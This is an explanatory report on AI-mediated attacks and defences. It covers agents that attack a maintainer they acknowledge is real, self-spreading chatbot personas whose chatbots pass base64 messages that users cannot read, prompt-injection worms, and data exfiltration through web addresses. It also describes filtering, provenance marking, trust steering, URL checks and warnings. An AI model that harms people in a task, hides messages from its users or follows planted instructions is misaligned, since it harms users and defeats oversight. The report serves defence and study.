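In August, AISI couldn't tell whether the agent understood that the maintainer was a real person. In its reasoning, the agent called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

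Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by returning to the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the agent continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

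After about four additions indicating that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every trial the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 trials.

The model often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

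The same model could correctly state that a person was real and then act as if the person weren't, so there may be no simple answer to what the agent "knew". Järviniemi and colleagues think the results support an explanation they call "motivated reasoning", in which the model, instead of weighing the evidence, wrongly concludes that its plan is acceptable.

Other models showed similar behaviour. Six of the seven in this experiment, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, frequently attacked in situations where they also answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. This may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, so it's unclear how it would behave outside one.

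An unavoidable weakness of these follow-up experiments is that the maintainer really was simulated, so a model that recognised this would have had a sound reason to continue. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often.

### Users who carry a persona to other chatbots

Some people spread an AI's messages willingly. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes users who posted text from their chatbots that could recreate the same kind of persona elsewhere. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases.

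A typical case began in April 2025, when someone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT reported that their chatbot had "awakened". The user then stopped posting about their earlier interests and posted almost entirely about the chatbot, which wrote more and more of the posts. Many of these chatbot personas had an almost religious interest in spirals, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas.

Users spread the personas with two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in another conversation. A "spore" is a longer description of one particular persona, which lets a user continue it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of this kind.

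Lopez's March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, reported that in about 30% of cases the persona went on to organise a project that the user carried out. Some projects spread seeds or spores, while others set up online communities or campaigned for AI rights. The stated aim of many manifestos that users posted was to get into the training data of future models.

Users also passed messages between chatbots by posting one chatbot's answer on Reddit and pasting the other chatbot's reply back into their own chat. One commented, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a common text encoding that people can't normally read. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules about non-violence, followed by a plan to post on social media and recruit people to test prompts. The two users probably didn't know what the messages said.

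Someone who posts a seed to awaken a persona elsewhere isn't strictly a courier, because they know roughly what the seed is for. The exchange shows how easily such a user can become one by passing on coded messages they can't read, since copying had already become a habit.

Lopez guesses from public posts that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases. That is a small share of ChatGPT's users, since 2,000 cases would be 1 in 95,000 of the 190 million daily users Lopez cites, and 20,000 would be 1 in 9,500. Lopez searched for accounts that fitted a pattern, so the collection can't show how often heavy chatbot use leads to this behaviour. Most posts didn't include the private conversations behind them, which makes it hard to tell who suggested what.

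### Who is spreading what

Several readers of Lopez's post questioned the comparison with parasites. One suggested that people who believe a chatbot is conscious may help it out of misguided altruism, thinking it is a fellow being in trouble. Another thought the humans were still taking the initiative and compared the model to a mirror that enlarges their half-formed ideas. A third compared the prompts to chain letters, which have no intentions but spread because they are short and include instructions to copy them.

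Lopez replied that the users' motives don't determine whether a persona is parasitic, because biological parasites don't need intentions either. Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it spreads and harms its user, for example by reinforcing false beliefs. One reader objected that Lopez had no data for the claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic. The post now says that they "seem parasitic in nature to me".

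*Persona Parasitology*, another reply, raises the question of what the comparison predicts. This is a useful test because the chain letter explanation already covers much of what Lopez observed. A stronger case that the AI is the source would need complete conversations in which the chatbot was the first to propose spreading the text, and a comparison of how often different models do so.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a conversation that partly supports both sides. The user asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The user made the request, as the sceptics would expect, but the chatbot then told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior", which gave the user a reason to continue.

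One reader of Lopez's post put most of the responsibility on users, but *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that even people who think carefully can be misled. In its mathematical model, a perfectly rational user talks to a chatbot that tends to tell people what they want to hear. The user could become confident in something false even if the chatbot stated only facts or the user knew that it might be flattering them. The model shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

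*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) examines how a persona could outlast the chatbot it came from. It focuses on Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, whose original instructions had leaked. Researchers gave 12 models either those instructions, the single sentence "You are Sydney", or no instructions, and had them write a total of 4,536 fairy tales. The single sentence doesn't describe the persona, so a model can respond to it as intended only if it learned about Sydney in training.

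A persona can spread through training data as well as through copied prompts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers trained a small model on texts from a "bliss" persona, then had it continue unrelated openings, such as a line about a teenager who won a science competition. One continuation included a request that readers share it and the lines "It is not a command. It is a seed." Nobody had asked for a message to spread, but the researchers had deliberately trained the model on that persona.

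A few posts may be enough to influence future models. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously fake papers. Chatbots later presented it as real to people who asked for medical information. A false claim about a rare disease has little other text to contradict it, though, so a few posts about spirals might have much less effect on a model trained on millions of ordinary conversations.

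### What a self-spreading prompt needs from a person

A self-spreading prompt is text that makes an AI system pass that text on to other systems. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published an early demonstration in 2024, called Morris II after a computer worm from 1988. They wrote emails that made an AI email assistant carry out an instruction and include the harmful text in its own messages. Other people's assistants then read those messages and did the same. The assistants handled email automatically, so nobody had to click on or copy anything.

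Agents that work together can also pass ideas to each other without people. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief and the goal of spreading it. That agent could only send messages to the others. The researchers counted an agent as converted if, at the end, its memory file clearly argued for the belief.

Concern for whales spread more easily among AI agents than harmful ideas such as the supremacy of AI over humans. The supremacy idea spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all spread. Few agents adopted the ideas when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

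Conversations between a person and a chatbot usually have no such connection to other people's chatbots. A prompt can spread from one to the next only if a user copies it out, someone else sees it and pastes it into their own assistant, the assistant takes on the persona, and the new user posts it again. The average number of new people who post the prompt because of one user is:

R = n × p × a × s

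Here, n is the number of people who see the prompt through one user's posts, p is the share of them who paste it into an assistant, a is the chance that the assistant takes on the persona, and s is the chance that the new user then posts the prompt. The prompt spreads to more and more people if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

Lopez's tests suggest that a was about 0.5 for a few seeds. For s, 0.3 is a high estimate because it counts all cases that led to a project, and not all projects involved sharing prompts. If we assume for illustration that 1,000 people saw each user's posts, the prompt would keep spreading only if more than 1 in 150 of them pasted it into an assistant (1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3)). Nobody has measured the real share. It could be much higher in communities that already believe in such personas than among the general public, so a prompt might spread only in those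 communities.

People are the slowest part of this chain, but they give the prompt advantages it wouldn't have in an automated system. A person can carry it between products that have no technical connection. They can improve it when it stops working, as the user in the chat logs did. Pasting it also gives it their authority as a user.

The spread also depends on the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and about half of the accounts Lopez was following have since stopped posting about spirals. The timing suggests that the model helped sustain the behaviour, although some users may have lost interest anyway.

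Many users campaigned for GPT-4o's return, and OpenAI restored it within days. According to CivAI, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the messages he received asking for the model back were "clearly written by 4o". These messages show people sending appeals written by the AI they wanted restored, but they don't show that GPT-4o was trying to save itself. The users had their own reasons for wanting it back, and they could simply have used it to help with their writing.

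## What can software do before a person has to judge?

Software can remove hidden instructions before they reach a model, keep an attacker's links and images out of the answer, and block some dangerous actions even after the model has followed an attacker's instructions. These measures can prevent more harm than getting people to notice attacks more often, because so few people notice attacks now. In one test, cleaning web pages and requiring the model to cite its sources cut the success rate of planted instructions from 24.9% to 4.7%. Software gives less protection against text that a courier pastes, because it usually treats that text as the user's own words.

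### How much each step matters

An attack through a courier succeeds only if several things happen in a row. Multiplying their rates gives the expected number of people harmed:

expected harms = N × c × m × (1 − d) × a

Here, N is the number of people who receive the harmful text, c is the share who pass it to an assistant, and m is the share of those cases in which the model follows the instruction. Among people who get a manipulated answer, d is the share who notice the manipulation, and a is the share of the rest who act on the answer.

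Suppose 1,000 people receive a document with a hidden instruction and 30% of them upload it. If the model obeys in 5% of those 300 uploads, 15 people get a manipulated answer. If 10% of them notice and 20% of the remaining 13.5 act on the answer, the attack harms 2.7 people on average. These inputs are only illustrative, but they can be used to compare measures.

In the 303-person study of compromised agents, the noticing rate, d, was 8.6% with the weakest warning and 25% with the strongest. That increase lowers the share of manipulated answers that go unnoticed from 91.4% to 75%, which cuts the expected harm by about 18%. Halving m would halve the expected harm. To get the same reduction from noticing alone, d would have to rise from 8.6% to about 54%.

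The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and often they aren't. If all 300 people upload the same document to the same assistant, the model will probably react in much the same way each time. An m of 5% could then mean a 5% chance that the attack harms 54 people and a 95% chance that it harms nobody. The average is still 2.7 people, but harm to many people at once is much more likely.

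A filter may also stop mainly crude attacks, which people are more likely to notice anyway. Suppose that half of the 15 successful attacks are crude, and that people notice 20% of those and none of the others. A filter that stops only the crude ones leaves 1.5 expected harms, compared with the 1.35 that halving m should give. The difference is small because people notice so few attacks.

The formula also assumes that anyone who notices is safe, but some people in the study of a manipulated security chatbot distrusted its advice and followed it anyway. The formula doesn't fit attacks that need no further action, such as an image that sends out data as soon as the answer appears.

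### Removing text that people can't see

Software can start lowering m before the model reads anything. Guo and Wei (2026) tested this in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, using a system that looks up web pages and answers questions from them. They made 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with planted instructions in five kinds of places, and compared three defenses. The first removed hidden text from the page's code. The second deleted invisible characters and replaced lookalikes. The third required the model to cite a passage for every sentence and to rewrite any sentence without a citation.

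| Where the instruction was | No defence | Hidden text removed | Characters cleaned | All three measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
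| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of cleaning worked only on the hiding places it was designed for. The lower of the two cleaning rates in each row averages about 10%, so the citation rule probably accounts for the rest of the drop to 4.7%. In the example above, a reduction of this size would lower the expected number of people harmed from 2.7 to about 0.5. Better noticing would have the same effect only if 83% of people noticed.

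Using both kinds of cleaning lowered the share of questions the system answered by only about 2 percentage points. Removing hidden text added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and cleaning the characters added 5.

Guo and Wei also used 2,350 real blogs, forums and documentation pages to test attacks rewritten to get past the defences. These attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time without defences and 5.4% of the time with all of them. But the attackers didn't know the system's exact instructions, and the models were mostly small and are now old. Nearly half of the attacks that still succeeded were plain instructions in the visible text, which cleaning can't remove because they aren't hidden.

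The table's entry on invisible characters needs qualification. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on trivia questions that contained invisible instructions, such as to reply with a particular wrong word. When the models weren't told about the hidden message, they followed it at most 1.1% of the time. When they still weren't told but could run code, which helps with decoding, the rate was between 0% and 11%. It reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases, but only when the developer's instructions explained how the message was encoded. Someone who can only plant text in a document can't normally add that explanation to the developer's instructions, so the lower rates are the relevant ones for couriers.

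Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text. Some Indian scripts need them to join letters correctly, and some emoji use one to combine several symbols. Graves therefore recommends removing only the patterns that encode messages. *enclawed* (2026), a set of safeguards for personal AI assistants, removes the joining characters too, but replaces each control character with a visible symbol. If an assistant also showed the cleaned text to the courier, these symbols would be a sign that something was wrong with the document.

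Companies disagree about who is responsible for stopping these attacks. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that the security firm FireTail tested invisible characters on six assistants in 2025. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, but Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google declined to fix the problem because the company considered it social engineering and so the user's responsibility. That position is hard to defend, since the user can't see the characters. One of Google's own help pages describes how someone can receive malicious content and refer to it "unintentionally" in a prompt.

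Other filters detect malicious meaning instead of hidden characters. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful instructions in emails and files. Depending on the result, Gemini blocks its whole answer, leaves out the harmful material or answers normally. When it blocks an answer, it shows the user a security notice, which could give a courier a reason not to forward the file.

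OpenAI doubts that such filters catch the more advanced attacks. Recognising a persuasive false email is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs. Updating the defences helps against attacks that someone has already found. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained automated attackers to look for weaknesses in its browser agent so that it could fix them before criminals used them.

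### Marking where text came from

If text has to reach the model, the application can at least mark it as someone else's. This requires provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from and who wrote it. Microsoft (2025) describes a technique called Spotlighting, which has three versions:

- The application puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the outside text.
- It puts a special character between all the words of the outside text.
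- It converts the outside text into a code that the model can read but that looks nothing like ordinary instructions.

In each version, the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. A random marker is harder to imitate than a fixed one because the attacker can't know it in advance. The versions differ in how well they protect against attacks and how much they interfere with the task.

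Microsoft calls Spotlighting a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. A deterministic defence blocks a particular attack every time, whatever the model does. Ye and colleagues found that models go largely by the style of a text and not its label, which is a reason to expect marking to give only limited protection.

Pasted text is harder to mark correctly. An application can detect that the user pasted something, but not who wrote it. People also paste their own notes and requests, so an assistant that treated every paste as untrusted would ignore some instructions its user wanted it to follow. A separate box for outside material would solve this, but only for people who used it.

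### Making a model rely less on what it reads

An October 2026 experiment tested whether researchers could change how far a model trusts its user, and how that affects prompt injection. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a model's willingness to act on something it can't check. In one example, a user asks how tightly to fasten some engine bolts, then says the manufacturer has emailed a higher figure than the assistant's. The trusting answer is to use the new figure, and the distrustful answer is to use it only if the updated sheet confirms it. Both answers help the user, so distrust here doesn't mean refusing.

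From 1,800 such pairs of answers, the team trained an adjustment to the model's internal activity. At each layer ℓ, a stage in the model's processing, they added it to the activity h:

h_ℓ → h_ℓ + α × v_ℓ

The direction v_ℓ separates trusting from distrustful answers, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. A positive α makes the model more trusting, and a negative α makes it less trusting. The team applied the adjustment to both the user's messages and tool outputs, the text an agent gets back from tools such as a calendar or a browser. They then ran 944 test cases in which a tool output contained a planted instruction, for example to transfer money.

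| Model | Attacks that succeeded, α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 (unchanged) | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 7.6% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 7.1% | 20.8% | 33.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6% | 4.1% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2.2% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 17.8% |

Lower trust reduced attacks on all six models, but higher trust increased them on only three. The protection came from lowering trust in the tool outputs. When Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust in the user's messages alone, the attack rate didn't fall, and for Qwen3.5 9B it rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. They suggest that a model that relies less on its user may rely more on the tool output, which contains the attack.

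A moderate adjustment had little effect on ordinary work for most models. The stronger one hurt performance more, lowering OLMo 3.1 32B's success rate on tasks without an attack from 32.3% to 21.5%.

The experiment suggests that distrusting users in general is the wrong defence against couriers. A better defence would set trust separately for each piece of text, as Lasnier and colleagues propose, with high trust for a verified user and low trust for web pages. Lowering trust in only the pasted part of a user's message might also work, but the experiment didn't test that. The experiment also used openly available models with their reasoning mode off, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can adjust trust this way, so users and most companies would have to wait for the model's developer to offer it.

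### Links that write the request and notes that remain

The safest simple design for pre-filled prompt links is to show the whole request and wait for the user to send it, which adds one click. This protection fails if a hidden setting lets a link submit the request by itself, as Varonis found with Copilot. An assistant could also mark the request as written by a website and refuse to let it change memory or search private accounts. A "Summarize" button would still work, because a summary requires neither.

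Employers can also search for these links. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* provides ready-made searches that check emails, Teams messages and records of clicks for links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". All the promotional prompts Microsoft found included such a phrase, but an advertiser who knows about the searches could choose other words.

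Microsoft lets Copilot users see and delete the notes saved in its memory, or turn memory off. Deleting helps only after a false note has been saved, and only if the user looks. If the assistant asked before saving, the user could reject a note while the document that caused it is still open, but an assistant that saves many notes would interrupt people often. A compromise would be to ask only when the assistant has read outside material in the same conversation.

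### Keeping an attacker's material out of the answer

If the model has followed a planted instruction, software can still change what the user sees. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, so an answer can't send out data by loading one. According to Google, Gemini also checks links against the company's list of unsafe sites and replaces bad ones with "suspicious link removed". The user loses some harmless images, and a new phishing site may not be on the list yet. The false Gmail warning in 0DIN's demonstration would have passed both checks, since it contained a phone number but no image or link.

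These rules work only where developers apply them. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack that made Gemini open a web address containing the user's saved information and location. The protections for images and links didn't cover the browsing tool, so Google had to fix that separately. Microsoft reports that it uses deterministic rules to block leaks through images and some untrusted links. However, the security company Checkmarx says that Microsoft didn't commit to fixing an image leak in Copilot Chat because Microsoft didn't consider the leak a vulnerability.

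Other programs can open a link even if the assistant doesn't. Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch posted links to show previews. Willison (2024) explains that if an attack makes a chatbot post a link with private data in the address, fetching the preview sends that data to the linked site before anyone clicks. Developers who connect a chatbot to Slack can turn off previews for its messages.

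Commands are harder to handle than images. Removing all commands from summaries would stop ClickFix attacks that reach people that way, but it would also make a summary of an installation guide useless. An assistant could instead show commands as quotations, with the name of the website they came from and no button for copying them. Labeling quoted text with its source would also have shown that the false alert in Permiso's demonstration was text from a GitHub page.

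Citations solve only part of this problem. In Guo and Wei's test, the citation rule cut successful attacks that used plain visible instructions by 78%, because the model had to base each sentence on a passage. But a model that is less likely to obey an attacker's text can still repeat it. If a page contains a false security warning, the model can quote it with a correct citation.

A shared conversation needs a label showing who made it, but a label may not be enough. People downloaded malware from the fake Claude page of July 2026 despite its label, though nobody knows how many others the label stopped. A company could also block commands in publicly shared conversations, but that would hinder programmers who share them for good reasons.

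### Checking an address before data leaves

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes Safe Url, the company's defence against attacks that send out data in a web address. A program with no access to anyone's conversations explores the public web, much as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. Before an agent opens an address on its own, the software checks whether the program has recorded that exact address.

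A web address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, so the agent may open it. If the address isn't in the record of public addresses, the agent has to try another way or ask the user. When it asks, it shows the user the address and warns that the address may contain information from the conversation.

A list of trusted websites would be simpler, but OpenAI gives two reasons against it. Many trusted sites can forward a visitor to another site, which an attacker could use to get around the list. A strict list would also cause many false alarms, and people would learn to click through them. Safe Url causes fewer false alarms, but it still flags harmless private links, such as one to a shared document, because they won't be on a public record.

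Safe Url covers ChatGPT's searches and page visits, including those in the Atlas browser and Deep Research. OpenAI says that the model refuses most known attempts to steal data, and that the check is for the rare cases in which it complies. The company doesn't report how many attacks the check has stopped or how often it interrupts harmless work.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he points out that an attacker can leak data through addresses that are already public. Someone with 36 recorded pages, one for each letter and digit, could make an agent visit them in the order that spells a secret. With 1,000 pages, one for each three-digit number, two visits would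 reveal a six-digit login code.

Rehberger suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in one session. That would disrupt the letter-by-letter method, because most words repeat letters, but it would rarely stop the two visits in this example. He also worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check or may not use it. Earlier protections were missing from the ChatGPT apps for Macs and iPhones.

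The check protects only against data leaking through a web address. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, so a ClickFix page already on the public record would pass.

### Limiting what an agent may do

OpenAI describes attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the agent, such as an email it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as sending a message. An attack needs both, so software can leave the source open and restrict the sink. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so it limits how much the worker can refund.

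Microsoft similarly advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection will happen and to design their systems to contain it. The simplest way is to give the agent less access. Companies can stop Copilot from summarising files they have labelled as sensitive. People who use the Atlas browser can run its agent without logging in to their accounts, which OpenAI recommends for tasks such as researching a holiday. A logged-out agent can't read the user's email, which protects the email from attackers but also means the agent can't look up a booking there.

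More precise rules depend on what the agent has already read. In Gemini for Workspace, Google restricts which tools the agent can use one after another, and it can change these rules quickly from one central system. Microsoft's research system FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security method in which software labels data by its origin and keeps the label on everything derived from it. A rule could then prevent an agent from sending private files to an address it found in a stranger's email. The rule would hold even if the email had fooled the model, because the model doesn't decide whether to apply it.

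Microsoft describes FIDES without giving test results. Rules of this kind also interfere with useful work. Someone who asks an agent to read an invoice and pay it wants the agent to act on a stranger's text. Software can limit the amount and allow payments only to known suppliers, but a person still has to decide whether to make the first payment to a new supplier.

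## Do warnings, confirmation requests and training help?

Phishing training, as employers usually run it, helps very little. In a trial with 19,789 hospital employees, training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Warnings next to a suspicious message did much better in one experiment, as did labels that explained a chatbot's manipulation as it happened in another. But in both experiments, the researchers already knew what to flag. Apple, Google and Opera added warnings about copied or pasted commands in 2026, but it isn't yet clear how many people heed them.

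### Two views of human vigilance

Many employers and governments see people as a necessary safeguard and want to equip them better. Ho and colleagues report that their university tells its staff to "Be a Human Firewall". The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends yearly security training and monthly simulated attacks for all healthcare organisations except small ones. The case for relying on people is that software misses some attacks, and some decisions depend on things only the user knows, such as whether they were expecting an invoice. In July 2026, for example, a maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code, and the attack failed because two people were suspicious.

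Critics answer that a system is badly designed if it is safe only while people stay alert. People have work to do besides security, and an attacker can keep trying until someone makes a mistake. At the hospital system, hundreds of employees avoided seven simulated messages and then clicked on the eighth. Smith and colleagues, who tested labels on a manipulative chatbot, also argue that users shouldn't be solely responsible for resisting manipulation.

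Both sides can accept that people sometimes catch attacks that software misses, but they disagree about how often a system should depend on this. Practical advice often combines the two views. For example, Microsoft recommends protecting against ClickFix by teaching employees to recognise the lures and disabling the Windows Run box for those who don't need it.

### What training achieves

The hospital system used two kinds of training. The first was a yearly course of videos and quizzes that every employee had to take. If its lessons faded over time, people who had just taken it should have clicked less than people who took it long ago. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between clicking and time since the course, and even employees who were overdue for it did about as well as those who had finished it within the past month. The course could still have had a benefit that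 lasts for more than a year without fading, but that seems unlikely because earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months.

The second kind, embedded training, appears when someone clicks on a simulated phishing link. The researchers randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. The control group saw only an error page. The other four groups saw a lesson that was either general or about the message they had clicked on, presented as either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

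Averaged over the ten lures, the control group clicked 13.76% of the time and the four training groups 12.04%, a difference of 1.7 points. Training reduced the odds of a click by an estimated 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%) in the study's statistical model, which adjusts for factors such as the month and the lure. So training probably does reduce clicks, but among 1,000 recipients it prevents about 17 of 138. The title of UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* is therefore slightly too strong.

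The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw a lesson, typically about 10% of employees in each round. Most of them ignored it. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. They completed later lessons as often as first ones, so the low completion rate wasn't simply due to fatigue.

Employees who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others in the same groups. The exercise may work, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who completed a page of text did no better than those who closed it. But the exercise took more effort than the page, so finishing it may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

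Other studies have found larger benefits, and their methods explain much of the difference:

- Many were laboratory studies with volunteers, who spent several minutes on the training and in one case 15. Employees in the middle of their work spent seconds.
- Some workplace studies followed click rates over time without an untrained group. If the later messages were less convincing, click rates would have fallen even without training.
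- One study of 19,000 employees did find an improvement, but it estimated the effect with a statistical model instead of assigning the training at random.

Randomised trials in workplaces have been less favourable. Ho and colleagues summarise a trial by Caputo and colleagues, which found that training made no significant difference over three rounds. Lain and colleagues offered training to half of their participants after a click. In that half, 801 people (roughly 11%) clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 (roughly 9%) in the other half.

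*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later experiment at a partner company, found that training helped slightly. According to Ho and colleagues, however, employees who received only an email about the consequences of failing future tests did just as well as those who received training, so the reminder may matter more than the training itself. The researchers also interviewed 25 employees and found that training could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence.

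The content of the lesson may matter too. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one message and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the lesson's effect from the click's. But the increase largely disappeared when the lesson dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts, or told people how to report a message. It grew slightly when the lesson pointed out the clues in the email, possibly because people who learn the clues in one message feel safer with the next, which has different clues.

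### Why some warnings work and others fade

A warning can appear just as someone is deciding whether to click, which may be months after their last training. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, people who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the simulated messages. Those who saw a warning above the message clicked on about 3.5% (2,716 clicks on roughly 78,600 messages). That is a reduction of about two thirds, compared with about one eighth for the hospital's training, though the comparison is rough because the organisations and messages were different. Adding the warnings was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had sent the messages themselves. A real mail filter has to recognise a message as suspicious before it can add a warning.

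People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. False alarms give them a good reason to. Suppose that one in 1,000 copied commands is malicious, and that a checking program flags 99% of the malicious commands and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999:

99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

So only about one warning in 11 would be right, and someone who ignored them all would usually come to no harm. If the program wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless commands, about half of its warnings would be right. The numbers are invented, but they show why a program that already catches most attacks gains more from fewer false alarms than from catching the last few attacks.

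A warning also has to interrupt people. In the 303-person study of compromised agents, participants reported something odd roughly three times as often when an alert stopped them as when they saw only a disclaimer at the start. An interruption that gives no reason may not be enough, since the person still has to work out what to look for.

Finally, a warning should make checking easy. Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues tried an early version of their labels on 12 people. It included a panel beside the chat that listed every manipulative tactic so far, with definitions and excerpts. Participants rarely used the panel and found the amount of information overwhelming. They paid more attention to short tags under the messages, and opened the details when they wanted to know more.

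### Warnings about copied and pasted commands

Software companies have begun to apply these ideas to ClickFix. In March 2026, Apple added an alert to macOS that can stop a command when someone pastes it into Terminal, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). According to the alert, scammers often use websites, chat agents, phone calls and other methods to get people to paste text into Terminal.

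Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes an alert for people who don't regularly use Terminal and who paste a command copied from somewhere like a website, a chat agent or an email. They can still choose "Paste Anyway". If macOS recognises known malware in the command, it blocks the command and shows a different alert.

This design should keep false alarms low, because people who paste commands every day don't see the general alert. It would suit someone like the Mac user who copied a disk-cleaning command from a shared ChatGPT conversation in December 2025. But it gives regular Terminal users no protection against new malware, and Trend Micro thinks the Claude campaign targeted technically skilled people. Apple doesn't report how many people paste anyway.

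Chrome's warning comes earlier, when someone copies the command (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*). Google announced it on 20 October 2026. According to *Chromeが「コピペ詐欺」対策を強化 危険なコマンド実行前に警告へ* (2026), from the Japanese software site ソフトアンテナ, Chrome sends a copied script to Google's servers for analysis if it looks dangerous. If the servers judge it malicious, Chrome warns the user before they can run it. Google says it keeps the data it collects to a minimum and doesn't use it to train AI models.

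The check works only for the about 1 billion people who have turned on Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode (Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*). Google says the mode makes people ten times safer (Li, 2026, *Google says Chrome’s Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*). But that figure is for the whole mode and doesn't measure what the new warning adds. People who turn on extra protection may also be more careful than others.

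The same update gave Chrome two levels of warning about websites. For a suspicious site, it shows a shield in the address bar and offers a way back. It shows a full red page only for sites that Google is sure are dangerous. This is a sensible response to habituation, because the red page stays rare and is usually right.

Opera introduced a similar feature, Paste Protect, in July 2026. *Opera is the first browser to natively protect you from clipboard attacks* (Benavides García, 2026) presents it as the first of its kind in a major browser.

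Windows Terminal has long had a simpler warning. According to text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), it asks for confirmation when pasted text contains a line break, which can make a command run at once. The warning depends on the line break, not on whether the command is harmful, so it helps only users who already suspect they might be under attack.

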